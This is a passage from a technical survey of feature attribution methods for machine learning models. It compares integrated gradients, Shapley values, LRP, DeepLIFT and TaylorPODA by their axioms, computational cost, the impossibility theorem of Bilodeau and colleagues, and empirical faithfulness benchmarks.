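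| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Removing single pixels | 0 | 2.46% |
| Removing patches of 2 by 2 pixels | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
| Expected gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

The small errors on the polynomial come from approximating an integral by a sum. The zeros for gradient times input are uninformative because the Taylor formula for that method is its definition.

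The test is narrower than the theory because Deng and colleagues computed only first- and second-order terms and used the input plus random noise as the baseline. A baseline near the input probably keeps the higher-order terms small, so the results may not hold for a black-image baseline. Second-order terms also cannot distinguish integrated gradients from the Shapley value. The only joint terms of that order have the form x₁x₂, with equal exponents, so both methods give each feature half. The methods start to differ at third order, which the test leaves out.

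### Where the framework breaks down

Sharing by exponent requires a Taylor series that converges at the input, but the dividends can be computed without one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for a given baseline, any function splits in exactly one way into a constant, effects of single features and pure interactions. They compute each part by adding and subtracting the function's outputs, without derivatives. The rules for the Shapley value and for removing features therefore hold for every model.

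The Taylor series of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) around (0, 0) is zero everywhere, but the pair x₁, x₂ has a Harsanyi dividend of 1 at (1, 1).

Deng and colleagues suggest studying softplus networks instead, but the softplus series, like that of the sigmoid, converges only within a limited range. With β = 10, the series of the smoothed unit around the baseline converges only while x₁ + x₂ is below about 1.05, so it does not converge at the input, where x₁ + x₂ = 2. A larger β brings the limit closer to 1, where the ReLU has its kink.

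Integrated gradients still works in these cases because its completeness does not depend on the Taylor series. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that the method is complete if the model's steepness is bounded and the model has a derivative at almost every point of each path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* shows that the scores of softplus networks approach those of the ReLU network they approximate, wherever the ReLU network's scores exist. So the scores remain well defined, but for a typical ReLU network we can no longer explain them as shares of Taylor terms.

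Gradient times input fits the framework awkwardly because it uses the derivative at the input, not at the baseline. Deng and colleagues handle this by expanding around the input. In that expansion, the method keeps only the first-order terms, so it violates the principle of low approximation error. In the expansion around the baseline, which the five-method comparison uses, it covers every term but counts many of them too often, which violates complete allocation.

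The formulas for relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP describe one layer at a time. In a single layer, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives exactly the same scores as integrated gradients, but the scores can differ when layers are stacked. Suppose one unit squares x₁, and a second adds x₂ and squares the sum, so that the network computes (x₁² + x₂)². At (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the output is 4. The Rescale rule divides this equally between the second unit's inputs, x₁² and x₂, so each feature scores 2. Integrated gradients gives 2.33 and 1.67. The three principles also don't establish with certainty how these methods treat a deep network as a whole.

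The link to Taylor terms also depends on the value function. Interventional Shapley values average over random baselines, so their dividends are averages of the dividends for each baseline, and the link still holds. Conditional Shapley values draw replacement values from a different distribution for each coalition, so they have no common point to expand around.

### TaylorPODA

Since the principles leave the division of an interaction open, one can treat the shares as settings to tune. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos (2025), in *TaylorPODA*, do this. They keep three requirements much like those of Deng and colleagues: each independent effect goes to its own feature, each interaction goes only to its members, and the scores satisfy completeness. Within these limits, every interaction gets its own set of shares. The score of feature i is

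φᵢ = v(D) − v(D without i) − Σ (1 − ξᵢ(S)) · a(S),

summed over all groups S of two or more features that contain i. D is the set of all features, and ξᵢ(S) is the share of the interaction of S that goes to i. The shares in each group are positive and add up to 1. The formula begins with the effect of removing feature i, which includes every interaction in full, and then takes back what belongs to the other members.

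For 3x₁ + 2x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), suppose a method gives x₁ a share ξ of the interaction term 2x₁²x₂ and gives x₂ the rest. The scores are then 3 + 2ξ for x₁ and 2 − 2ξ for x₂. Shapley values use ξ = 1/2, and integrated gradients use ξ = 2/3.

To choose the shares, Tang and colleagues draw 16 random candidates and keep the one with the lowest AUP, the area under the prediction recovery error curve. They compute the AUP by ranking the features by the absolute size of their scores, revealing them to the model in that order, and adding up the gaps at each step between the model's actual output and its average output given the revealed features. A low AUP means that a few top-ranked features bring the average output close to the actual output.

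The AUP comparison used smooth neural networks and 100 predictions from each of six datasets. WeightedSHAP, a 2022 variant of the Shapley value, also searches for a low AUP by changing the weights of the coalitions, but its scores don't necessarily add up to the output.

| Dataset | SHAP | TaylorPODA | WeightedSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.874 | 0.601 | 0.519 |
| Rice varieties | 0.668 | 0.493 | 0.470 |
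| Titanic passengers | 0.516 | 0.444 | 0.392 |
| Age of abalone | 0.161 | 0.092 | 0.104 |
| California house prices | 0.186 | 0.154 | 0.133 |
| Strength of concrete | 0.274 | 0.221 | 0.226 |

TaylorPODA outperformed SHAP on every dataset, and did so again with ReLU networks and boosted trees. WeightedSHAP outperformed TaylorPODA on four of the six datasets, so TaylorPODA's advantage over WeightedSHAP is completeness rather than a lower AUP.

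The comparison with SHAP favors TaylorPODA, because TaylorPODA chooses its scores using the same measure that is used to judge them. It improved on SHAP by at most 0.01 in the three classification tasks on Inclusion AUC, another measure of feature rankings.

A more basic problem is that AUP depends only on the ranking. In the two-feature example, x₁ ranks first for every permitted value of ξ, so every possible division has the same AUP. The search would return an arbitrary one, so for the same prediction, one run could give scores of 3.2 and 1.8 and another 4.8 and 0.2. The tuned scores may rank features well, but their sizes are less reliable than the ranking.

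The full method evaluates every coalition of features, which is impossible for images, so for handwritten digits Tang and colleagues ignore interactions among more than a chosen number of features. They argue that large groups of features rarely interact much in trained networks. In their house-price model, most interactions were below 5% of the largest.

But this shortcut leaves the larger interactions in the scores. The formula starts from the effect of removing a feature and then subtracts the other members' shares of each group, but the shortcut skips this subtraction for the larger groups. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros and a limit of two features, each feature scores 1, so the scores add up to 3 although the output is 1. The shortened version therefore treats large interactions exactly as occlusion does, and it loses the completeness that distinguished TaylorPODA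 from WeightedSHAP.

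## Guarantees and costs side by side

The shortened version of TaylorPODA needs fewer model evaluations but no longer satisfies completeness. Other attribution methods also involve trade-offs between the properties they satisfy, the model access they need and the number of times they run the model.

### Properties by method

In the table, "yes" means a method has the property for every model it can explain. If the property holds only under some condition, the cell gives that condition.

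| Method | Completeness | Dummy | Symmetry | Linearity | Implementation invariance | Uniqueness theorem | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | ReLU networks without biases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | With extra conditions | Gradients |
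| First-order Taylor at a root | If the remainder is zero | Yes | If the root has equal values for both features | If all the models share one root | If the search uses only outputs and gradients | None | Gradients |
| LRP-0 on ReLU networks | Without biases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Internals |
| LRP with z-plus | If no bias is positive and f(x) > 0 | No | No | No | No | None | Internals |
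| AttnLRP | No | No | No | Yes | No | None | Internals |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | None | Internals |
| Leave-one-out | If features don't interact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Outputs |
| Shapley, single baseline or interventional | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a fixed value function | Outputs |
| Shapley, conditional | Yes | No | If the data treat both features alike | Yes | Yes | For a fixed value function | Outputs, data distribution |

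The guarantees in the gradient rows require derivatives to exist wherever the method uses them, a condition that fails when a path runs along a kink. With many baselines, symmetry also requires the two features to be interchangeable in the baseline data. Conditional Shapley values have a "no" for dummy because they can credit a feature that the model ignores, even though Shapley's own dummy axiom holds for the conditional game.

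Sampling weakens some of the guarantees. Averaging over random orderings still satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom exactly, but it gives two symmetric features equal scores only on average. Sampled KernelSHAP still satisfies completeness, but its regression can give a dummy feature a small nonzero score.

The columns for dummy and implementation invariance are connected, because a linear method that violates implementation invariance also violates dummy. Suppose two networks compute the same function. Subtracting one from the other gives a network that always outputs zero, so every feature in it is a dummy. A method that satisfies dummy gives all of these features a score of zero, and by linearity the two original networks must then have equal scores.

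DeepLIFT is an example. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

The two networks compute the same function, and both output 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of zeros, the Rescale rule gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. For the difference between the networks, which is zero everywhere, it gives −0.5 and 0.5. AttnLRP also gives nonzero scores for a function that is always zero. For (x₁x₂)x₃ − x₁(x₂x₃) at (2, 3, 4), its scores are −6, 0 and 6.

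The survey by Sarpong and Commey has a larger matrix, with 27 methods, and credits some methods with more properties. It lists DeepLIFT as satisfying dummy, which holds if a feature has no connection to the output but not if its effects cancel. It also lists LRP as linear, which is true of LRP-0 but not of z-plus. At (3, 1), the z-plus scores are 5 and 0 for ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and 3 and 1 for ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so if z-plus were linear, the first function minus the second would score 2 and −1. Using z-plus in both layers gives 1 and 0 instead, because the second neuron's contribution is negative and it gets no relevance.

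### The cost for a text of 100 tokens

Suppose we want to explain one output of a language model on a 100-token text, such as the logit for a positive review.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, LRP | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 + 100 | 0 |
| Sampled Shapley values, 100 evaluations per token | 10,000 | 0 |
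| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0 |

If a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and a backward pass 20, the gradient takes 0.03 seconds, leave-one-out 1 second, integrated gradients 1.5 seconds and sampled Shapley values 100 seconds. Exact Shapley values would take about 4 × 10²⁰ years. Batching masked copies of the text shortens the time if there is enough memory, and a larger model lengthens it, but neither changes the number of model evaluations each method needs.

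Other choices change the number of forward passes. An interventional value function with 50 background texts multiplies the number for sampled Shapley values by 50, to 500,000. Grouping the tokens into ten sentences reduces the number for exact Shapley values to 1,024, which is often feasible, but the scores then don't measure the contribution of single words.

The amount of compute also depends on the number of outputs. One forward pass returns the scores of all classes, so leave-one-out can explain 100 classes with the same 101 passes. An ordinary backward pass starts from a single output, so the gradient method needs 100 backward passes. It therefore loses much of its compute advantage when someone compares explanations across many outputs.

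### Three models with the same score

Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values satisfy all five properties in the table.

Take three models of a single feature, with baseline 0 and input 2:

| Model | Output at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x − ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each output goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness the score is 1 in all three cases. But near the input, the first model's output rises, the second's falls and the third's is flat. The score, the prediction and the baseline output are therefore not enough to tell these models apart.

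*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim published in PNAS in January 2024, generalizes this kind of example into a theorem. It treats the use of an explanation as a hypothesis test. A user applies some rule, possibly random, to the scores to decide between two claims about the model, for instance that raising a feature slightly would raise the output or would lower it.

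The rule's sensitivity is the probability of answering "it rises" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability of answering "it falls" when that is true. Each is the worst case over all the models for which the claim holds. Guesses that ignore the scores have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1. For example, a coin toss has ½ for each, and a rule that always answers "it rises" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

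The theorem has two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't restrict what it does further away. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces are sufficient, and neural networks can represent them. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about, so that the model can be changed there. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any complete and linear attribution method, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, so no rule for reading the scores is better than guessing.

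The proof uses models that are sums of one-feature functions h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d). The score of feature i is then hᵢ(xᵢ) − hᵢ(x′ᵢ), by the same reasoning as for linear models. We can give hᵢ any shape near the input, then change it farther from the input to get the score we want. The second model above reaches a score of 1 this way, since it climbs to 2 between 0 and 1, then falls. If a rule answers "it rises" with probability p when the score is 1, it is right with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second, and these probabilities sum to 1.

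By linearity, the same construction also works for models with interactions. The function 2x₁ − 4·ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, so its score is zero, but its slope at x₁ = 2 is −2. If the baseline for x₁ is 0 and the input is 2, adding this function to any network changes the network's local behaviour but leaves every score unchanged.

The argument also relies on the dummy property, either as a separate assumption or as part of the definition of linearity. Without it, a method could give x₁ its partial derivative at the input and give x₂ whatever remains of f(x) − f(x′). Under the definitions used here, that method is complete and linear, yet its score for x₁ is exactly the model's slope in x₁. It avoids the theorem only because it can give x₂ a nonzero score in models that do not depend on x₂, which violates dummy. Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values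 satisfy dummy, so the theorem applies to both.

### Recourse and spurious features

One common use of attribution scores is recourse, where someone with an unfavourable prediction wants to know what to change. Kumar and colleagues' one-feature example shows that a high Shapley value isn't enough to determine this. If the feature is a loan applicant's income, income has the same Shapley value in the first and second models above, but earning more helps only in the first.

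A developer looking for spurious features also wants to know whether the model reacts to something it should ignore, such as a watermark in an image. A score of 1 or zero doesn't show whether a small change to the feature would affect the prediction. The model can be flat around the input when the score is 1, and it can be steep there when the score is zero, as with the function 2x₁ − 4·ReLU(x₁ − 1).

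One option for recourse is to adapt the method to the question. In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) modify both SHAP-type scores and counterfactual explanations, which show a changed input that would have received a different decision. They prove that the modified versions are equivalent under certain conditions. The equivalence doesn't extend to ordinary SHAP scores.

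Even a score that describes the model correctly may mislead someone about the data. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the model outputs x₁ − x₂ to recover the signal. At (3, 1) with a baseline of zeros, x₂ scores −1 although it has no statistical association with the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists the gradient, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, integrated gradients and both marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that give suppressors non-zero scores. I don't consider this an error in the methods, since the model does use x₂. But a developer who removes x₂ as spurious would make the model worse.

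### The experiments

A worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces models like the ones in its proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained models on eight datasets and used attribution scores to answer questions about recourse and spurious features. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the score threshold changes. Random guessing gives the diagonal line.

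Tests based on integrated gradients and SHAP often did little better than random guessing, which is the diagonal on the paper's plots, so the problem isn't limited to artificial functions. The paper plots the curves but doesn't tabulate the areas under them, so it is hard to tell how large the shortfall was on average or to compare the methods precisely. The results also depend on the baseline and on how large a region around the input the question covers.

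The paper adds an average-case result to the worst-case one. An average-case result depends on which models are considered likely. If the rising and falling models are equally likely beforehand, they remain equally likely after a score of 1. If training rarely produces the falling model, the score does carry information, but that information comes from knowing how training behaves.

### Why the gradient escapes, and why asking again works better

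At the input 2, the three models have gradients of 1, −1 and 0. The plain gradient distinguishes them because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

This advantage is limited to very small changes. If the second derivative along a feature never exceeds M in size, then moving the feature by s changes the output by the slope times s, with an error of at most ½Ms². With a slope of 1 and M = 10, the gradient is guaranteed to predict the right direction only for moves smaller than 0.2. Without a bound on M, the output can reverse direction immediately beyond the input. In a ReLU network, the prediction is exact within the linear region around the input, but in a large network the edge of that region is usually very close.

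The same bound shows when a complete score can help determine the sign of the slope. For one feature at a distance t from its baseline, the score differs from slope times t by at most ½Mt². A score of 1 from a baseline 2 away therefore fixes the sign only if M is below 0.5. A closer baseline would allow more curvature, but the score would then cover a smaller change in the feature.

The most direct approach is to evaluate the model again. At x = 2.5, the three models output 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so one evaluation tells them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once a user has stated the task concretely, repeated evaluations can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. They also prove a guarantee for this approach, which by their calculation requires about 20,000 evaluations.

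That count is large for a single question, but only twice the count for sampled Shapley values on 100 tokens. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard inequality for averages, explains counts of this size. Estimating how often a random change within some range improves the prediction takes about 18,400 evaluations for accuracy within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and about 740 for accuracy within five points, however many features the model has. The sample could still miss a rare but important change.

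### What the theorem leaves open

The scores are still correct despite the theorem, since a score of 1 accounts for the rise between baseline and input in all three models. But that rise is not enough to infer how a model behaves near the input.

It also doesn't apply to narrow model classes. In a linear model, dividing the attribution score by the feature's change from the baseline gives the exact slope. If a bank constrains its model so that the output never falls as income rises, the second model is ruled out, and the constraint already guarantees that more income can't hurt, without any attribution score.

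A method that lacks completeness can still fail on the same counterexample. Leave-one-out scores are not complete when features interact, but they equal the complete scores when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. All three models above get a leave-one-out score of 1.

Later papers sometimes claim more than the theorem proves. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, summarise it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients and Shapley values have both, and the theorem is about methods that do. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can combine these two properties with a faithfulness-style criterion, and infer that disagreement among methods is unavoidable. Their claim is defensible if "faithfulness" means answering questions about local behaviour over a rich class of models. The inference doesn't follow, because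 the theorem compares one method's scores for different models, not different methods' scores for one model.

Caraker and colleagues' own theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance when some features are strongly correlated. Retraining with a different random seed can produce two equally good models that rely on different members of a correlated pair. The ranking must then change between the models, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two features tied. The theorem calls a ranking "complete" if it puts every pair in order, which is unrelated to scores adding up. They propose averaging SHAP importances over 25 or more models and accepting ties, so the result no longer describes any single model.

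### Follow-up work

The published follow-ups mostly extend the theorem or present other results alongside it, and none of those discussed here disputes the proof. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) regards failure on highly nonlinear models as unsurprising and proves its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single correlation. It also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. It criticises the earlier work for offering no clear way forward, which seems unfair because that work recommends querying the model directly.

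In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all functions in a class that match the model's prediction at the input, then keep only those with the same explanation. They compare the two sets by Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1 at n random points. An explanation is informative if the second set has lower complexity than the first.

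| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1 | Functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth, if n is large enough |

A bound on the gradient alone is not enough. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11, so the slope at one point is almost useless for estimating the overall trend. A developer can fix this by also certifying that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input.

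The result for SHAP is less obvious because SHAP values depend on the model's outputs across much of the data. But at a given input, they depend only on the overall average and on outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample with tiny leaves that avoid all those points, and still keep the average at the required value. Günther and colleagues show that this happens even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

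They conclude that explanations of complex models give no tangible information whatsoever, a stronger claim than their definition supports. A gradient that is uninformative under their definition still gives the exact slope at the input, and the SHAP values and the prediction together still give the model's average output. Their definition measures only what an explanation reveals about the model's ability to fit other points. They do not analyze integrated gradients, which they note might behave differently because its path covers a larger part of the input space.

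## What tests on trained models found

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for a trained network, so researchers test the methods indirectly. They change the input, the training data or the model and check whether the scores are consistent with the result, or they build a task in which they know which features matter. Each of these tests favors some families of methods over others.

### Removing and restoring features

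A deletion test removes features from highest score to lowest and records the model's output after each step. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve, the average output over the steps. A good ranking makes this area small for deletion and large for insertion.

In the study-room model, adding the book, the desk and then the lamp gives outputs of 0, 3, 3 and 5, an average of 2.75. Adding the book last gives 0, 0, 0 and 5, an average of 1.25. The test result depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their sizes.

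The first step of a deletion test measures the leave-one-out effect of the top-ranked feature, and an insertion test follows one of the orderings that the Shapley value averages over. Both tests therefore favour methods that compute scores by removing features, especially if they use the same replacement values as the test. Among these methods, those that remove several features at once have an advantage. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) scored the words in 100 inputs to a model with 0.8 billion parameters. KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly altered inputs, both did better than leave-one-out on the deletion test.

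Removing features also creates inputs unlike any in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness: the scores must predict the effects of a specified kind of change to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. It concludes that gradient methods fail the first condition and perturbation methods fail the second. This conclusion is too broad, because a model trained on masked text, such as BERT, has already seen inputs with masked words.

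### Retraining, random weights and planted evidence

Hooker and colleagues' remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on the rest and measures the loss of accuracy. Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar to the model, but the new model may use different features from the old one. In the copied-feature example, where the old model uses only x₁, removing x₁ doesn't reduce accuracy because the new model can use its copy, x₂. The test therefore rates gradients and interventional Shapley values poorly, even though they single out the feature the old model used. Conditional Shapley values do better because they rank both features at the top, and removing both lowers accuracy. Retraining thus favours scores that reflect which features carry information in the data over scores that reflect which features the model uses. It also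 requires access that many users lack, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed another test in 2018. It replaces a network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the explanation changes. The test favours noisy methods such as gradients and penalises z-plus, which largely ignores the later layers.

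*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight-randomization test on ViT-B/16, an image transformer. With all weights random, maps from the αβ-rule (α = 2, β = 1) still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the trained model's maps, the highest of any method. On VGG-16, an older network, the correlation for LRP-ε was 0.34. LRP-ε is close to gradient times input, so some of that similarity may come from multiplying by the same image. The paper also found that the routes relevance takes through the network changed as soon as the first layer was randomized, even where the maps stayed similar, but this doesn't help a user who sees only the map.

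Synthetic tasks come closest to providing a known answer, but that answer describes the data, and the model may have learned something else. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, simulated cells with 128 genes, each regulated by ten others. They trained a model to predict what happens when one gene is disturbed, then checked whether LRP identified the genes that it directly regulates. The relevance LRP assigned to the disturbance, the model's predicted changes, and the effect of deleting the disturbance from the input all recovered these links about equally well. The simulated data revealed far more of the links than any of the three, so the weak recovery was mostly due to the model.

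Tests with planted evidence favour methods that define importance the same way the test does. If a test counts only features associated with the answer as correct, gradients, LRP and SHAP all lose points for crediting a suppressor that the model uses. The equivalent test for photographs checks whether high scores fall on the labelled object. It favours methods that follow strong activations, such as z-plus, and penalises a correct explanation if the model relies on the background.

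### Three families on one image model

*Playing the Network Backward* also has one of the few comparisons that cover all three families and report running times. The comparison used ViT-B/16 and 565 test images with outlined objects. KernelSHAP scored 80 patches of similar pixels per image, using 2,208 samples. The table's first two columns measure how well the scores match the object. The removal test covers the first 20% of the pixels, and instability is the largest change in the map after small changes to the image. Lower is better for both.

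| Method | Share of scores on object | Top pixel on object | Removal test | Instability | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 samples | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 0.597 | 1.12 |
| LRP-gamma | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 0.897 | 6.71 |
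| The paper's new rule | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 | 0.17 |

KernelSHAP took 67 times as long as AttnLRP and did worse on the removal test, even though that kind of test should suit it. Its patches are probably too coarse for ranking pixels. They also inflate its score in the second column, because all pixels in a patch share one score and the paper counts a hit if any pixel of the top patch lies on the object. When the paper instead drew a single pixel from the patch, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

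The new rule, a variant of the αβ-rule that concentrates relevance on the strongest routes, placed a larger share of its scores on the object than any other method. It did worse than both LRP rules on removal, so a method that matches the object well is not necessarily faithful. The table uses the settings that located objects best on 50 other images. With settings chosen for faithfulness, the new rule improved to 6.78 but was still behind. The paper comes from Berlin institutes where much of LRP originated, but it reports a search over settings for every method that has any.

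*DeepFaith* (2025) reports run times for LRP and integrated gradients on six image set-ups. LRP took 7 to 18 milliseconds per image, and integrated gradients took 49 to 111.

### High scores through the wrong pathway

A high insertion score shows that the top-ranked pixels can produce the prediction, but not that the model used them in the same way for the full image. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, showed this with EQO, a method that optimises a set of nested masks to score as high as possible on insertion. EQO belongs to none of the three families and is included here because it exposes this weakness in the test.

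Their check works as follows:

1. Run the original image and find the channels in the last feature block that support the prediction, switching them off one at a time until the class probability has halved.
2. Repeat the insertion test with those channels off.
3. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

A ratio near 1 means the pixels produce the prediction in some other way. The table gives results for VGG-16 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. RISE scores pixels by the average output over random masks, and ClipGrad is a constraint that Zhang and McMillan added to EQO.

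| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Ratio with channels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.339 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.347 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.357 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 |

EQO had the highest insertion score by a wide margin, but it kept 79% of that score when the supporting channels were switched off. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the drop for the other methods is not just due to damage to the network. EQO could also start from an entirely black image and make the model predict 94.7% of the other classes when they were chosen as targets.

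ClipGrad blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value for the original image. This cut the black-image rate to 0.1% and brought the ratio down to the level of the established methods, but it also greatly reduced the insertion score. On the transformer DeiT-Small, the black-image test again flagged EQO, but a version of the ratio that masks patches of the image did not, with EQO scoring 0.453 and AttnLRP 0.467. The ratio is therefore a useful warning sign on convolutional networks but much weaker evidence on transformers.

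Among the ordinary methods in the table, integrated gradients came first on deletion and last on insertion. A likely reason is that its top pixels tend to be scattered. Removing scattered pixels ruins an image quickly, but restoring them shows very little of it. Reporting only one of the two tests can therefore make the same method look best or worst.

### Text and gene sequences

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared LRP with gradient methods on three transformers that read a cell's active genes. Two are language models that receive the gene names as text, and the third, scGPT, also receives expression values. They masked the genes from the least relevant to the most relevant, then in the reverse order, and subtracted the second area from the first:

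| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights held fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP, AttnLRP rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Integrated gradients nearly matched LRP on the smallest language model but did worse than random scores on scGPT. Gradient times input did worse than random scores on both language models, consistent with its known failure at LayerNorm. The team used this same test to choose the combination of LRP rules for each model, which gives LRP some advantage, but that advantage seems too small to explain the gaps on the last two models.

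Comparisons on ordinary text are less complete. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, ran integrated gradients and KernelSHAP on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews. Integrated gradients highlighted emotional words, and its explanations changed little between similar sentences. KernelSHAP was slower, and its explanations varied with the background data and input format. Kancharla judged the explanations by eye and reported no scores or running times. KernelSHAP uses the background data as its baseline, so sensitivity to that data is not necessarily a fault.

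*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports running times for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. A plain gradient and gradient times input each took 0.63 seconds, integrated gradients took 6.45, and two methods that replace or blank out tokens took 17.5 and 45.2. The slower methods were not necessarily better. On a test of how well high-scoring words preserve the prediction of the 70-billion-parameter version, integrated gradients got 0.745 and randomly assigned word scores got 0.707. The gradient (0.704), gradient times input (0.698) and Value Zeroing (0.721), the slowest method, were all close to random.

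SHAP and integrated gradients performed about equally well in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). The study used both methods to score 116 internal features from a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activations as many features, only a few of them active at once. It then changed each feature directly and measured the effect. For a small nonlinear network that used these features, the sizes of the scores correlated with the sizes of the effects at 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for integrated gradients. Neither method reliably predicted the direction of the effects.

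For a linear predictor, the two methods gave identical results, as they must in theory, and again missed the direction. The predictor's weights had a correlation of 0.410 with it. The likely reason for the difference is that a feature's score changes sign when the feature is below its baseline, whereas its weight always gives the effect of an increase.

### How far methods disagree

For a February 2022 study, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees paid most attention to the top features, their order and their signs, so the team based its measures of agreement on these. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both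 explanations.

One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the first group measures how sensitive the prediction is to each feature, and the second measures how much each feature contributes to it.

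On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. With about 44 words per text, two random rankings would match in about 2% of positions. Feature agreement was higher. For instance, it was 0.61 between the gradient and gradient times input, where chance would give 0.25. On photographs, agreement depended heavily on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

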